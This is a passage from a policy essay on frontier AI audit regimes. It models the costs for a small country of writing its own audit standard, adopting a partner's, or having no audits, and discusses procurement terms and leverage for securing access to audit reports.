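A national regulator would also need a rule on how it may use what it learns. Piper Alderman reports that the committee proposes barring authorities from penalising a company on the basis of certain incident information it must give them, although regulators could still investigate independently. Extending this protection to everything in an audit file would go too far, because a developer could then make a serious breach harder to punish by handing over evidence of it. A narrower rule could protect prompt incident reports while still allowing enforcement based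 on the auditor's findings.

### A small country with few specialists

An imaginary country of two million people has two specialists and no developer's office. Its losses from AI are a tenth of those in the original model, so L is 10, and g is 6 under an adopted standard or 2 under its own. The other costs don't shrink with the population. Drafting a standard takes as much work as before, and a developer pays as much for an extra audit.

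Writing its own standard would cost the country 2.5 × 10 + 2.5 × (2 + 10) + 30 = 85. It would be better off with no audits, which would cost 50. Adopting a standard and accepting foreign reports would cost 0.5 × 10 + 4.5 × 6 + 5 = 37. If it adopted the same standard but required a separate audit, the cost would rise to 82.

Half a year is too optimistic because no regulator yet has a working frontier audit system whose reports the country could accept. The first reports under the Illinois law might arrive in mid-2028. Waiting until then would raise the cost of adopting to 41, still below 50. The auditors promised under the White House accord may finish sooner, but the accord does not specify what they must test.

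L should include only losses that the country can prevent by acting on a report, for example by keeping a risky model out of its hospitals. It should not include losses prevented when a developer fixes a flaw that a foreign auditor found, because the country benefits from those fixes anyway. With a start in mid-2028, adopting is worth its cost only if L is above about 3.6. L may not reach even 3.6 for a country that does not intend to restrict any model, whatever the auditors find.

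| Layer | Choice for the small country | Fact that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Adopt a larger partner's criteria unchanged | A serious local incident involves a risk that the partner's audits don't cover |
| Engagement standards | Adopt the partner's standard and follow its latest edition, with a right to object | A new edition drops the duty to record test runs |
| Auditor requirements | Accept auditors licensed by the partner | The partner lets developers control or influence their auditors |
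| Auditor oversight | Rely on the partner's supervisor, but keep the power to reject a report or restrict a model | The supervisor stops inspecting files or won't answer questions about them |

Following the latest edition makes sense here because two specialists could not keep updating a reference to a specific edition. They can instead spend their time reading the reports and testing models in the local language. If a safety filter fails in that language, the country can act on its own result and tell its partner without changing the adopted standard.

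The country can also gain some access as a customer. Tam advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting duties, and a government can do the same when it buys AI for its ministries. Its contract could require the developer to supply each new audit report within a week, list what it has redacted and let a specialist read the full version under supervision. A developer might refuse these terms for a small sale, so several small countries would have a better chance if they bought together.

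A large data centre would change the country's position more than a third specialist would. If a developer wanted to train frontier models there, the government could make its approval of the project conditional on early access and a visit by its own inspectors. It would still have little reason to write its own standard, but it could ask for changes to the one it had adopted and expect an answer.
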